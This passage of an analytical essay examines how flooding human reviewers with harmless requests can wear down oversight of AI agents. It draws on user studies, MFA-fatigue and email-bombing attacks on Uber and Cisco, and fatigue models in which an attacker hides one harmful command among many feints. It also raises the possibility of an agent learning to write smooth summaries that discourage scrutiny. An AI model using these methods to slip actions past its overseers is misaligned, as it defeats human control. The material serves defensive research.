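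The better prompts took about twice as long to judge. At 16 seconds per decision, a reviewer can handle about 220 requests an hour, and at 33 seconds about 110. The extra time is worthwhile on an ordinary day, but during a flood it leaves more requests unchecked, and someone in a hurry may ignore the extra information anyway.

Clearer displays can also make people overconfident. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

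### Habituation or earned trust?

Most of these studies lasted minutes or relied on people's memories. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers for months. They used public records of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Their sample was 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

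Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten equal groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 27.9 percent in the least experienced group to 42.4 percent in the most experienced, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and 28 percent of reviewers approved less often in the second half. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A growing backlog is a likelier explanation for the longer delay than more time spent reading.

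Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approval of agents' code. But all the main agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more if the code is getting better. Some evidence counts against this second explanation, because approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among newcomers too. But each person's experience also grows over time, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, but that fits both habituation to agents and improvement in the agents.

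Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of effort, but better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. Without an independent measure of code quality, we can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

People may also change how they supervise without giving up supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. If they do keep watching, that may be a sensible use of limited attention.

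Whether a reviewer's trust in an agent is justified matters a lot in everyday work but less during an attack, because trust rests on the agent's past behavior and an attacker can change what the agent asks for. After 200 harmless requests, a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent may be just as likely to miss the harmful one as a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the command was clearly dangerous no matter how well the agent had behaved before.

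### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in. Someone who supervises an agent has to understand the task well enough to judge each request, anticipate side effects and remember what the agent has already done. Because she no longer does the task herself, she gradually loses the knowledge this requires.

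They think current products make this worse. The same person is supposed to get her own work done with the agent and guard against its mistakes, and every careful check slows her down. Training could reinforce the problem if a company treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write smooth, confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

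Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it is still working. They accept that better displays would help, but argue that no display can make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

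Evidence for short-term inattention is much stronger than evidence for lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so a break might reverse it. Yu and colleagues' reviewers commented less over several months, but nobody tested whether they had become less able to find faults. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

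A similar loop could operate without retraining. Some proposed permission systems learn what to allow from a user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a system that infers preferences from them could get those preferences wrong. An attacker might be able to exploit this by prompting a long run of harmless requests, and the learned permissions would remain after the requests stopped.

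None of these studies exposed people to a deliberate flood. The requests came from a fixed list or at the pace of an agent doing ordinary work, and nobody tried to exhaust the reviewers or time a request for when they were most tired. Most participants were developers or volunteers, and trained analysts who expect attacks might do better. Researchers could test the effect of flooding directly with Anthropic's method of swapping one prompt if they varied how fast requests arrived, kept the dangerous command the same and randomized its position.

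## How have attackers flooded human reviewers so far?

Criminals have deliberately flooded people in real attacks, and some victims have published accounts. In most of the well-documented cases, the target was one person rather than a security team, and the attacker wanted a single approval. Other floods seem to have distracted people from a theft or confused someone into accepting a fake offer of help. Even when a flood clearly took place, it is often much less clear whether anyone meant it to wear people out.

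### Repeated login prompts

Many companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. In one common version, the user approves or refuses each login by tapping a notification on their phone. This makes the user the only reviewer of a small approval queue. An attacker who has stolen the password can add a request to the queue by trying to log in, and can keep trying until the user gives in. Security companies call this MFA fatigue, push spray or prompt bombing.

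An attacker got into Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password from criminals who stole it with malware on the contractor's own device. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several employees' accounts and some internal tools, posted a message to the whole company on Slack, and downloaded some Slack messages and invoice information. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold sensitive user information. It believes the attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$, a group that had breached several other technology companies that year.

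Uber doesn't say how many requests the contractor received or why the contractor accepted one. A person who claimed to be the attacker told security researchers at the time that he had sent prompts for over an hour, then messaged the contractor, posing as Uber's IT staff, and said that accepting would stop the prompts. Uber doesn't mention this message in its statement. If the story is true, the contractor may have believed that accepting was the right thing to do, which is a different failure from tapping the wrong button out of exhaustion.

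Cisco, the networking equipment maker, had a similar intrusion a few months earlier. Its security research group, Cisco Talos (2022), traced the break-in to an employee who had saved work passwords in a browser linked to a personal Google account. The attacker took over that account, then sent the employee login requests to approve and also phoned them. An employee reported several calls over several days from people who claimed to work for support organisations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a request.

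The attacker then registered new devices for approving logins to the account, so one approval from the employee was enough for lasting access. Cisco's security team noticed when the attacker gained administrator rights and logged in to many systems. The team removed the attacker, who spent the following weeks trying to return. The attacker stole login data and the contents of one employee's online folder. Cisco Talos says the folder's contents were not sensitive.

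In both cases the attacker clearly meant to get a request accepted, because only someone with the password could have triggered the requests and repeating them had no other purpose. It is less certain that repetition is why one was accepted. The Cisco employee faced both prompts and persuasive callers, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

Both people also had an unusually easy question to answer. To judge a login request, a user only has to know whether she is logging in at that moment. A reviewer deciding whether to isolate a server needs evidence about the server, the network and the business. If a flood can lead people to answer the easy question wrongly, it may also work on reviewers who are better informed but face harder questions.

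### How often users accept

Microsoft and Cisco can count MFA fatigue attacks because they run login systems for many companies. Microsoft saw about 6,000 attempts a day in the year to mid-2023. If one in a hundred had succeeded, attackers would have gained about 60 accounts a day.

That success rate is a guess, but not an arbitrary one. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1 percent of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Weinert, who was then Microsoft's director of identity security, meant requests that can be approved without entering anything from the login screen. (Microsoft has since made users of its app type in a number from that screen, which someone who isn't logging in can't see.)

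Figures from Duo, Cisco's login product, are a little higher. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports that users accepted 5 percent of the fraudulent requests in 15,000 attacks from June 2023 to May 2024. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that most people who accepted had received one to five requests, often during working hours.

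The word "fatigue" fits these cases poorly, because three notifications don't exhaust anyone. Some of these users were probably logging in to something and mistook the attacker's request for their own, which would explain why working hours suited the attackers. Others may have approved by reflex, because nearly every earlier request had been genuine. The attackers took advantage of this habituation, but the users' ordinary logins had produced it.

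Repeating a request can also raise the attacker's chance of success without tiring the user. If a user has a 1 percent chance of accepting each request, independently of the others, five requests give the attacker a 4.9 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and 69 requests give a 50 percent chance. The 4.9 percent is close to Duo's 5 percent, but this may be a coincidence because the two companies counted different things. Real users' responses also aren't independent, since some users grow suspicious and report the attack, while others become more likely to accept.

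The same arithmetic applies when an attacker sends one request to each of many people. An attacker with the passwords of 100 employees has a 63 percent chance that at least one of them accepts the first request, and no employee sees a flood. This would not trigger a limit on how many requests one person receives. In an organisation with several reviewers, the chance that the least careful one says yes may matter more than the average reviewer's performance.

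Long floods may still be dangerous. Duo's figure describes only the people who accepted, and most of them may have received few requests because most attackers send few. To find out whether the thirtieth request is more dangerous than the first, researchers would need to know how many people received thirty and refused them all.

The attacks have continued, but counts from different companies can't be combined into a trend. IT Brew reports that Cisco's incident responders found a user had accepted a fraudulent request in 25 percent of the cases they handled in early 2024. That share is high partly because companies call in responders after an attack has worked. Push spray was the second most common type of attack on MFA in the 2024 review by Cisco Talos (2025), behind trying common passwords on many accounts. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as quoted by the security company DomainTools,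 found prompt bombing in 14 percent of social engineering incidents, in which the attacker manipulates a person.

Software flaws have since overtaken stolen passwords as the leading entry point for the first time, accounting for 31 percent of breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). As stolen passwords become relatively less common as a way in, prompt flooding, which depends on them, could also make up a smaller share of breaches. The number of attacks may still be high because the total is growing.

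### Floods of email and a helpful caller

In a second kind of flood, the attacker tries to make the victim feel that something has gone wrong. The attacker signs the victim's email address up for newsletters and online services, which send hundreds or thousands of confirmation messages. These are hard for a spam filter to reject because most come from legitimate companies and are harmless on their own.

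Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes two uses for an email flood. The older one is to hide an important message, such as a fraud alert, a password reset or notice of a bank transfer. The newer one, which became common in 2025, is to create a problem that the attacker can offer to fix. The attacker calls or writes on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, and claims to be from IT support. The attacker then guides the victim through installing a remote-access program and uses it to take control of the computer.

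In May 2024, Microsoft warned about a criminal group it calls Storm-1811, which flooded people's inboxes, then posed as IT support and offered to help. In some cases the group went on to install Black Basta, a program that locks up files for ransom.

The attacker's intent is unusually clear here because the caller mentions the flood. A stranger who calls offering to stop it almost certainly caused it, whereas thousands of newsletters without a call could be a prank or a broken mailing list. The person who answers can also report what the caller said. Microsoft rates email bombing among the most effective social engineering tactics of 2025, but doesn't say how many of these floods led to a break-in.

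Malicious calls over Teams, the second half of the scheme, have grown quickly. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) lists the growth of threats on Teams among the quarter's main trends. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline*, which summarises the figures, reports that these calls rose 31 percent from April to May and another 27 percent into June, and reached nearly ten times their level in mid-2025. Email phishing declined slightly over the same months. The figures cover all malicious Teams calls and don't separate out those that followed an email flood.

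The victims of this scheme wanted the flood to stop, and accepted help from the person who had started it. They did not make a careless decision about any item in the flood, and may not have opened a single newsletter. Something similar could happen to an approval queue. A reviewer with 300 requests on her screen would be glad to hear from a colleague, or someone posing as one, who knew which setting would stop them. Once the organisation had switched off the review, the attacker would not need approval for any particular request. The accounts above include no reports of this happening to an AI system's reviewers, but users of coding agents already switch off their approval prompts without any encouragement.

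### Tools that make detectors raise false alarms

Security teams have known for 25 years that outsiders can trigger alarms at will. In 2001 the programmer Coretez Giovanni publicised Stick, a tool that produced harmless traffic matching the published detection rules of Snort, a free program that monitors networks for attacks. A similar tool, Snot, appeared around the same time. Later that year Samuel Patton, William Yurcik and David Doss analysed the weakness in a paper on what they called "squealing" false positives.

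These detectors raised an alarm whenever traffic matched a rule describing an attack, even if the traffic could do no damage. Anyone could read the rules and produce traffic that matched them. Snort's developers responded by making it check whether suspicious traffic belonged to a real connection, which made many of the fakes easy to discard. But an attacker who opens a real connection can still fake an attack.

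These tools showed that alarm floods are technically possible, but they are poor evidence that attackers have used such floods to hide an intrusion. Much of the concern in 2001 was that the detection software itself would be overwhelmed, and triggering thousands of alarms on demand does not show whether an analyst would then miss a real attack. Today's SOCs also receive so many alarms from innocent causes that a deliberate flood might be hard to recognise. At NCSA, the supercomputing centre, an investigator who saw only the alerts could easily have mistaken the hired testers' activity for a malicious flood.

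### Outages as cover for a theft

Attackers can also occupy a security team by creating an emergency. A denial-of-service attack sends a website or network so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. Staff who might otherwise notice a quieter attack are then busy restoring the service.

In April 2011, intruders took personal details from about 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network. Activists using the name Anonymous had been attacking Sony's websites that month in protest at its lawsuit against a programmer. Kazuo Hirai, who ran Sony's games business, wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives in May that the security teams had been working hard to defend against those attacks, which may have made the intrusion harder to detect quickly, "all perhaps by design". He added that Sony might never know whether the activists were working with the intruders or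 had unwittingly provided cover.

Hirai's letter is evidence that the outages and the theft happened close together and that the same people had to deal with both. It isn't evidence that anyone planned this, and Hirai didn't claim it was. The activists had their own public reason for attacking Sony, and a thief could have benefited from the disruption without arranging it. Sony also had an interest in emphasizing the distraction, because a company distracted by a clever enemy looks better than one with weak security. Britain's data protection regulator later fined Sony £250,000 and concluded that it could have prevented the breach by keeping its software up to date, a failure that the distraction doesn't explain.

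The evidence from American banks is somewhat better. In September 2012 the FBI and two partner organisations warned banks about criminals who stole employees' logins and used them to send money abroad. In some cases, a denial-of-service attack hit the bank's website before or after the transfers. The FBI thought the attacks were probably meant to keep staff from noticing a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it.

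The same coincidence is more convincing at several banks than at one company. The timing also makes sense, because a bank can often recover a transfer if it acts within hours, so delaying staff by an afternoon could let the thief keep the whole sum. But the FBI inferred the motive from the timing and hedged with the word "likely". It also didn't report in its warning how often the attacks had actually slowed staff down.

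### Do phishing campaigns target the analysts?

More recently, The Hacker News' *Attackers Don't Just Send Phishing* (2026) claims that attackers use mass phishing to exhaust the people who investigate it. In its account, an attacker sends a company thousands of crude phishing messages, which employees report. As the reports pile up in the SOC, analysts begin to spend less time on each. Among the thousands are a few carefully written messages to people with access to important systems, designed to resemble the routine business mail that hurried analysts have learned to pass over.

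Each step is credible. An attacker can send a fake message almost for free, but an analyst needs minutes to check it. Training employees to report more phishing makes the problem worse, as the article points out, because their reports add to the queue.

The evidence that attackers flood reviewers on purpose is weak. The article says that "red team exercises and incident reports" have documented it, but names no report, victim, attacker or date. An organisation employs a red team to test its defences by attacking it, so these exercises can show that the method is feasible, but not that criminals use it. Conifers.ai, which sells an AI system for investigating phishing, contributed the article and recommends that system at the end. The article also says, without naming a source, that 66 percent of SOC teams can't keep up with their alerts, which is close to the unsupported figure in Fuchs's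 paper.

The article calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, a term Huang and Zhu (2021) proposed in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* for a mathematical model of feints. Their paper analyses what such an attack could achieve, using a stylised example of an overloaded operator in a nuclear control room.

Timing alone can't show whether a mass phishing campaign was meant to hide a targeted message. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails from April to June 2026, according to Paubox, or more than 80 million a day. At a large company, almost any carefully targeted message will arrive during some mass campaign, whoever sent it. Even criminals who aren't trying to flood reviewers have reason to send phishing in bulk, because a few recipients will fall for it.

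A persuasive incident report would link the bulk messages and the targeted one to the same attacker, for example through shared servers or a captured conversation between the attackers about the plan. It would also show that the targeted message waited in the backlog or got a hasty review, and that this affected the outcome. The Hacker News provides neither kind of evidence. The claim is currently a reasonable suspicion that may well be true, and a defender loses little by preparing for it.

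### A flood that nobody planned

Open-source software projects have been flooded with security reports even though no attacker was behind it. Outsiders can report security flaws to these projects privately, and volunteers then check whether the flaws are real. Many projects have paid rewards for genuine reports. Language models made it easy to write a report that looks expert, and people hoping for a reward or just credit began submitting reports they had not checked and often didn't understand.

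The best-known case is curl, a data transfer program built into billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in July 2025 that each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours each. That adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. About a fifth of the year's submissions were what he called AI slop, and only about 5 percent of all submissions had turned out to describe a real vulnerability, a much lower share than in earlier years.

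The team received only a few reports a week, a tiny number by the standards of a SOC. The reports still exhausted the team, because an expert had to read code and disprove a plausible argument for each one. How many items a reviewer can handle depends on how long each takes to refute, so an attacker who can write convincing requests doesn't need to write many.

curl's maintainers tried several remedies. They asked submitters to disclose whether they had used AI, and banned people who sent in worthless reports. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying rewards. The scheme had paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, so ending it had a real cost, but it also removed the main reason to submit a guess. They moved reporting to a different website as well, and moved it back soon afterwards.

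Then the reports improved. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that he was getting less slop but still a very high number of reports, many of them really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, gave a similar account that spring. Reports there had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and most were now correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers.

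This second flood is in some ways harder to deal with. Banning careless submitters and removing rewards discourage bad reports, but neither helps when the reports are accurate and the bugs need fixing. An approval queue full of sensible requests from honest AI agents would pose the same problem.

curl also shows how little a reviewer can tell about intent from the load itself. Stenberg compared the slop to a denial-of-service attack, and the effect on his team was much the same as if somebody had organised one. As far as anyone has shown, the people responsible were acting separately and wanted money or recognition. A malicious group could have hidden a campaign among them, and the maintainers would have had no obvious way to notice.

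### How well documented is flooding?

Floods meant to get a single approval from one person are well documented. Two large companies have described such attacks against them, and the firms that run login systems have counted thousands of attempts. Email floods followed by a fake support call are documented almost as well. The evidence is weaker for floods meant to hide an intrusion from a whole SOC. There are working tools, suggestive coincidences and a plausible theory, but none of the cases above proves both that an attacker planned such a flood and that it made analysts miss something.

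Some of this difference comes from what investigators can see. After a flood of login prompts, they have a log of every request and a user who remembers tapping "approve". When a SOC overlooks an intrusion among thousands of alerts, investigators have to reconstruct what tired people failed to notice, and may not learn who caused the alerts. If the flood hides the attack completely, nobody investigates. There are therefore probably more real cases than proven ones. But victims may also be wrong to suspect a deliberate flood, since an organisation that has missed an attack will naturally wonder whether somebody distracted it.

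Attackers may also have a good reason not to flood a SOC, since the noise can expose an intrusion that would otherwise go unnoticed. Cisco caught its intruder after the intruder logged in to many machines. At NCSA, an analyst caught the loudest attack within hours, while four quieter ones set off no network alerts.

That reason is weaker against a deferential AI. An intruder whom the AI has already spotted no longer gains from staying quiet, and may need only to delay the one approval that would cut off the compromised server. An attacker who wants the AI to do something harmful needs a person to approve it, as the attackers of Uber and Cisco did. The lack of proven floods against SOCs should therefore only mildly reassure organisations that have people approve an AI's actions, because this arrangement gives attackers a reason to flood that most SOCs never gave them.

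## Can asking a human more often make a system less safe?

Asking a person more often can eventually let more harm through if needless questions make the reviewer worse at judging the important ones. A cautious organisation may want its AI to ask about almost everything. That would be the safest rule if the reviewer judged every request equally well, because each extra question could only catch more mistakes.

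In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. Turan uses a model to show how the second guard could be more dangerous, even though most people would call it safer.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The guard in the model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It escalates actions that reach a chosen threshold and lets the rest go ahead, so a lower threshold means more questions. The reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when the guard asks her about it:

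r(L) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − C))

L is the number of requests she has reviewed, including the current one. C is her capacity, the number she can review before she begins to tire. Up to that point, she catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, she misses a dangerous action 10 percent of the time on her 30th review, 50 percent on her 50th, and 80 percent from her 65th onwards. She doesn't recover during the session.

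Turan ran this model on 125 coding actions, using risk scores from fixed rules and a language model. Turan labelled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should be blocked. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
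|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a human too often can make a system less safe, because reviewing many safe actions tires the reviewer and makes her more likely to approve a dangerous one. Asking too rarely also lets dangerous actions through, because the guard underrates some of them and never sends them for review. The fewest dangerous actions get through when the rate of review is somewhere in between.

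A rule for when to ask follows from the formula. Suppose an action has a probability p of being dangerous, and the guard expects to send the reviewer D dangerous actions later, while her reliability is falling. Asking about this action catches a danger with probability p × r. It also moves each later request one place back, which costs two percentage points of reliability every time. If all dangers are equally bad, asking makes the system safer only when

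p × r > 0.02 × D

With a fresh reviewer and one dangerous action expected later, the guard should ask only about actions with more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer will stay within her capacity all day, D is zero and every question is worth asking. The number of requests therefore matters rather than the percentage of actions escalated, so an agent that takes only 20 actions a day can ask about all of them.

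An earlier paper, *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, makes the same point in economic terms. It treats each unnecessary prompt as a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on others, because the prompt uses up attention that other warnings need.

The percentages in the table are a poor guide to real systems. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so even a perfect guard, which would escalate only those 83, would overload a reviewer with a capacity of 25. By the formula, 37 percent of them would still get through. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so a good guard can help more. If five actions in 1,000 are dangerous and they come at random times, escalating everything lets about 76 percent of them through. A guard that escalated only 25 actions, including all five dangerous ones, would let none through.

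"Dangerous" is also a broad label here. It includes actions that only needed someone's approval, such as discarding work that exists nowhere else, and a careful reviewer might well allow them. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

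Asking less often can be safer only if the guard is also better than chance at choosing which actions to escalate. If it chose at random, escalating everything would always catch the most danger in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, while an unreviewed action always goes ahead. A better guard improves the trade-off, as would anything that kept reviewers alert for longer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the conflict between security and the burden on users is not inevitable, and attributes it to a lack of research into the human side. Approval prompts were the most burdensome safeguard in its survey, yet 15 of the 21 systems used them.

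### Fifty harmless requests

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful request behind a series of harmless ones. If a reviewer has a capacity of 25 and a cautious guard escalates 88 percent of harmless actions, 44 of 50 harmless requests reach her before the harmful one. By that 45th review, her reliability has fallen to 0.6, so the harmful request gets through 40 percent of the time. A more selective guard that escalates 26 percent of harmless actions sends her only 13 of the 50, and she is still fully reliable when the harmful one arrives.

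The table applies the same formula to other floods.

| Harmless requests | Chance that the harmful one gets through, cautious guard | Same chance, selective guard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 40% | 0% |
| 100 | 80% | 4% |
| 150 | 80% | 30% |
| 250 | 80% | 80% |

The selective guard fully protects the reviewer until the flood approaches 100 requests, and loses all of its advantage at about 250. The attacker needs about 3.4 times as many harmless requests (88/26) to tire her to any given level.

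These results overstate the selective guard's safety, because the simulation assumes it always escalates the harmful request. In Turan's tests, the guard caught every dangerous action only if it escalated nearly every safe one, so a guard that escalates 26 percent of safe actions must let some dangerous ones through without asking a human. Suppose the selective guard fails to escalate one harmful action in five and the cautious guard escalates them all. The selective guard is then safer during the 50-request flood, with a 20 percent chance of failure compared with 40 percent for the cautious guard, but it is less safe whenever there is no flood.

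The harmless requests in the simulation are also ordinary ones, which the guard escalates no more often than other safe actions, while feints are designed to look suspicious. If both guards escalated all 50 feints, the harmful request would be the 51st review and would get through 52 percent of the time with either guard. The reason for asking less was that the guard could tell harmless actions from harmful ones, and it loses that ability if an attacker can make feints look risky and the harmful action look routine. The case for asking less is therefore stronger for an agent's everyday requests than for a flood from someone who has studied the guard.

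### Alerts that interrupt each other

A flood can also prevent a reviewer from finishing any check properly. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) developed their earlier model of "informational denial of service", in which an attacker overloads people with feints to hide real attacks. In this model, a person monitors alerts for an industrial plant. Feints and real attacks arrive one after another at random intervals, and each raises an alert labelled with its source and apparent importance. Feints tend to get the less important label, but not reliably.

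The operator needs time to tell whether an alert is real. New alerts that arrive in the meantime may tempt her to switch to them, and if too many arrive, stress makes her less efficient. An alert she doesn't finish checking goes into a queue for later, when it may be too late to respond.

The proposed defence is to play down some alerts. Whenever the operator starts an inspection, software shows the next few alerts in a pale colour or without a sound, so that she can concentrate. The benefit is easiest to calculate for an operator who drops her work for every alert she notices. If the software hides the next m alerts completely, she finishes the inspection only if no more than m arrive while she is working on it. When alerts arrive independently of one another, the chance of this is

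P(finish) = e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!]

where β is the rate at which alerts arrive and d is the time the inspection takes. If an inspection takes 15 seconds and alerts arrive every 15 seconds on average, she finishes 37 percent of inspections with nothing hidden and 98 percent with three alerts hidden. If alerts arrive six times as often, she finishes only 15 percent even with three hidden.

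The result depends only on β multiplied by d, so doubling the number of alerts has the same effect as doubling the time each one takes to check. This fits curl's experience, where a few bogus reports a week exhausted the security team because each took hours to refute.

Playing down an alert is risky because it may be a real attack. Huang and Zhu had their software learn by trial and error how many alerts to play down. In the simulation, each alert that the operator failed to resolve cost the organisation $300, and identifying a real attack earned it $100 or $500. The software learned to play down three alerts each time. Expected costs fell by 20 percent after important alerts about physical equipment, and by about 16 percent after the other three kinds of alert. Three was the most the simulation allowed, so playing down four might have worked even better. The dollar amounts are rough assumptions,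 and different ones would give different savings.

The savings disappeared when feints took attackers little effort and made up more than 80 percent of the attacks. This is a serious limit for a defence against flooding. In the night analyst example, 299 of the 300 requests were feints.

### What a flood costs the attacker

In Huang and Zhu's simulation, a real attack costs four cents to launch and a feint costs less. Attacking more often raises both the organisation's losses and the attacker's costs, so the most destructive floods can cost the attacker more than they bring in, which Huang and Zhu call the attacker's dilemma.

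The attacker's best mix of feints and real attacks also depends on the price of a feint. On a budget of $270 a day, if a feint costs a tenth as much as a real attack, the attacker does more damage by sending a larger share of feints. If a feint costs half as much, the attacker does best with roughly equal numbers of each, because the budget buys fewer events and a larger share of feints would leave too few real attacks.

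These prices are assumptions as well, and the dilemma may be weaker than it sounds. At a tenth of four cents, $270 buys 67,500 feints a day, or more than one every two seconds. The comparison of costs and gains is also loose, because the attacker's costs cover a 24-hour shift, while the organisation's losses are a running total that gives less weight to later inspections. At a fixed price per attack, the attacker's costs grow in proportion to the frequency of attacks, not exponentially as Huang and Zhu describe. Their simulation shows that a flood could stop being worthwhile at some size, but it can't be used to work out that size for a real organisation.

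Getting caught is probably the bigger problem for the attacker. Neither model includes it, but it is easy to add to Turan's. Suppose each harmless request has a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker before the harmful one reaches the reviewer. An attacker who sends a flood of the ideal size then succeeds about 38 percent of the time against the cautious guard and 8 percent against the selective one. Without the risk of exposure, a large enough flood succeeds 80 percent of the time against either. A guard that only forces the attacker to send more requests can therefore be valuable if somebody is looking for the source of the flood.

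### If people tire differently

Neither model uses measurements of people reviewing requests. Turan states that the shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption. Huang and Zhu based their operator's efficiency on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 finding that performance is best under moderate stress, and chose their own numbers for it.

Turan's fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is certainly unrealistic. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. Multiplying the whole reliability curve by 0.17 doesn't change the best escalation rate, because it reduces the number of dangers caught by the same factor at every rate. But it makes the choice of rate matter much less. With a capacity of 25, about 90 percent of dangerous actions would get through at the best rate, and 93 percent if the guard escalated everything. An organisation with reviewers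 like these would gain far more from finding better reviewers or improving what they see than from adjusting its threshold.

The speed of the decline matters more. The table compares Turan's assumption with three groups of real people.

| Reviewers | Items reviewed | Detection compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's simulated reviewer, capacity 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Anthropic's testers | 50 or more | about 30% |
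| Radiologists in a 1997 study | 100 | 85% |
| Experts in English breast screening | 200 | no measurable change |

The 1997 figure comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to check its simulations. The radiologists found 78 percent of cancers at first and 66 percent after 100 readings, a loss of 0.12 percentage points per reading. Turan's reviewer loses two points per review once she starts to tire, about 17 times as much. At the radiologists' rate of decline, 44 needless reviews would raise the chance of a miss by only about five points.

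The screening result is the strongest evidence against assuming fatigue. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women during their normal work. Across 200 cases without a long break, the experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. They still found as many cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though a manager who saw the same changes in an approval queue might take them for rubber-stamping.

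The experts could also set their own pace and take breaks when they liked, which a flood prevents. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' field study did fine in long sessions unless the workload was high. A trained analyst facing a flood has the experts' skill but not their control over the work, so it is hard to say which row of the table would apply to her.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the shape of the curve matters. In their simulations, a program decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image, and the person's accuracy changes with the number she has done. Sharing the work beat leaving it all to either of them when her accuracy peaked after about 40 images and then declined, and also when it fell from above 90 percent to below 50 percent within 80 images. Sharing had no such advantage when her accuracy stayed above 80 percent, because she was always more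 accurate than the AI, which was right about 65 percent of the time.

A middle rate of asking therefore still has an advantage if Turan's straight decline is replaced by a curve with a warm-up and a gradual drop, but not if people stay reliable. For any curve that falls with workload, however gently, a harmless request can only reduce the reviewer's chance of catching a later harmful one. Whether that reduction justifies asking less depends on the guard and on how fast the reviewer tires.

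### If the flood makes people suspicious

A sudden jump in requests might also make reviewers more wary. Neither model includes this effect, which could reverse their results if reviewers became more reliable as the flood grew.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave when they expect threats. In a browser game, players raced the clock to approve or refuse an AI agent's commands, about 34 percent of which were threats. Over some 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats, whereas 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved the one dangerous command they saw. The players had chosen to play a security game and knew it was a test, so the frequency of threats may not explain all of the difference.

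Suspicion can also make people refuse too much. About 35 percent of Wauters's players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Turan's simulation measures only the dangerous actions that get through, so a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score, even though in a real queue she would also block useful requests, such as one to isolate an intruder's server.

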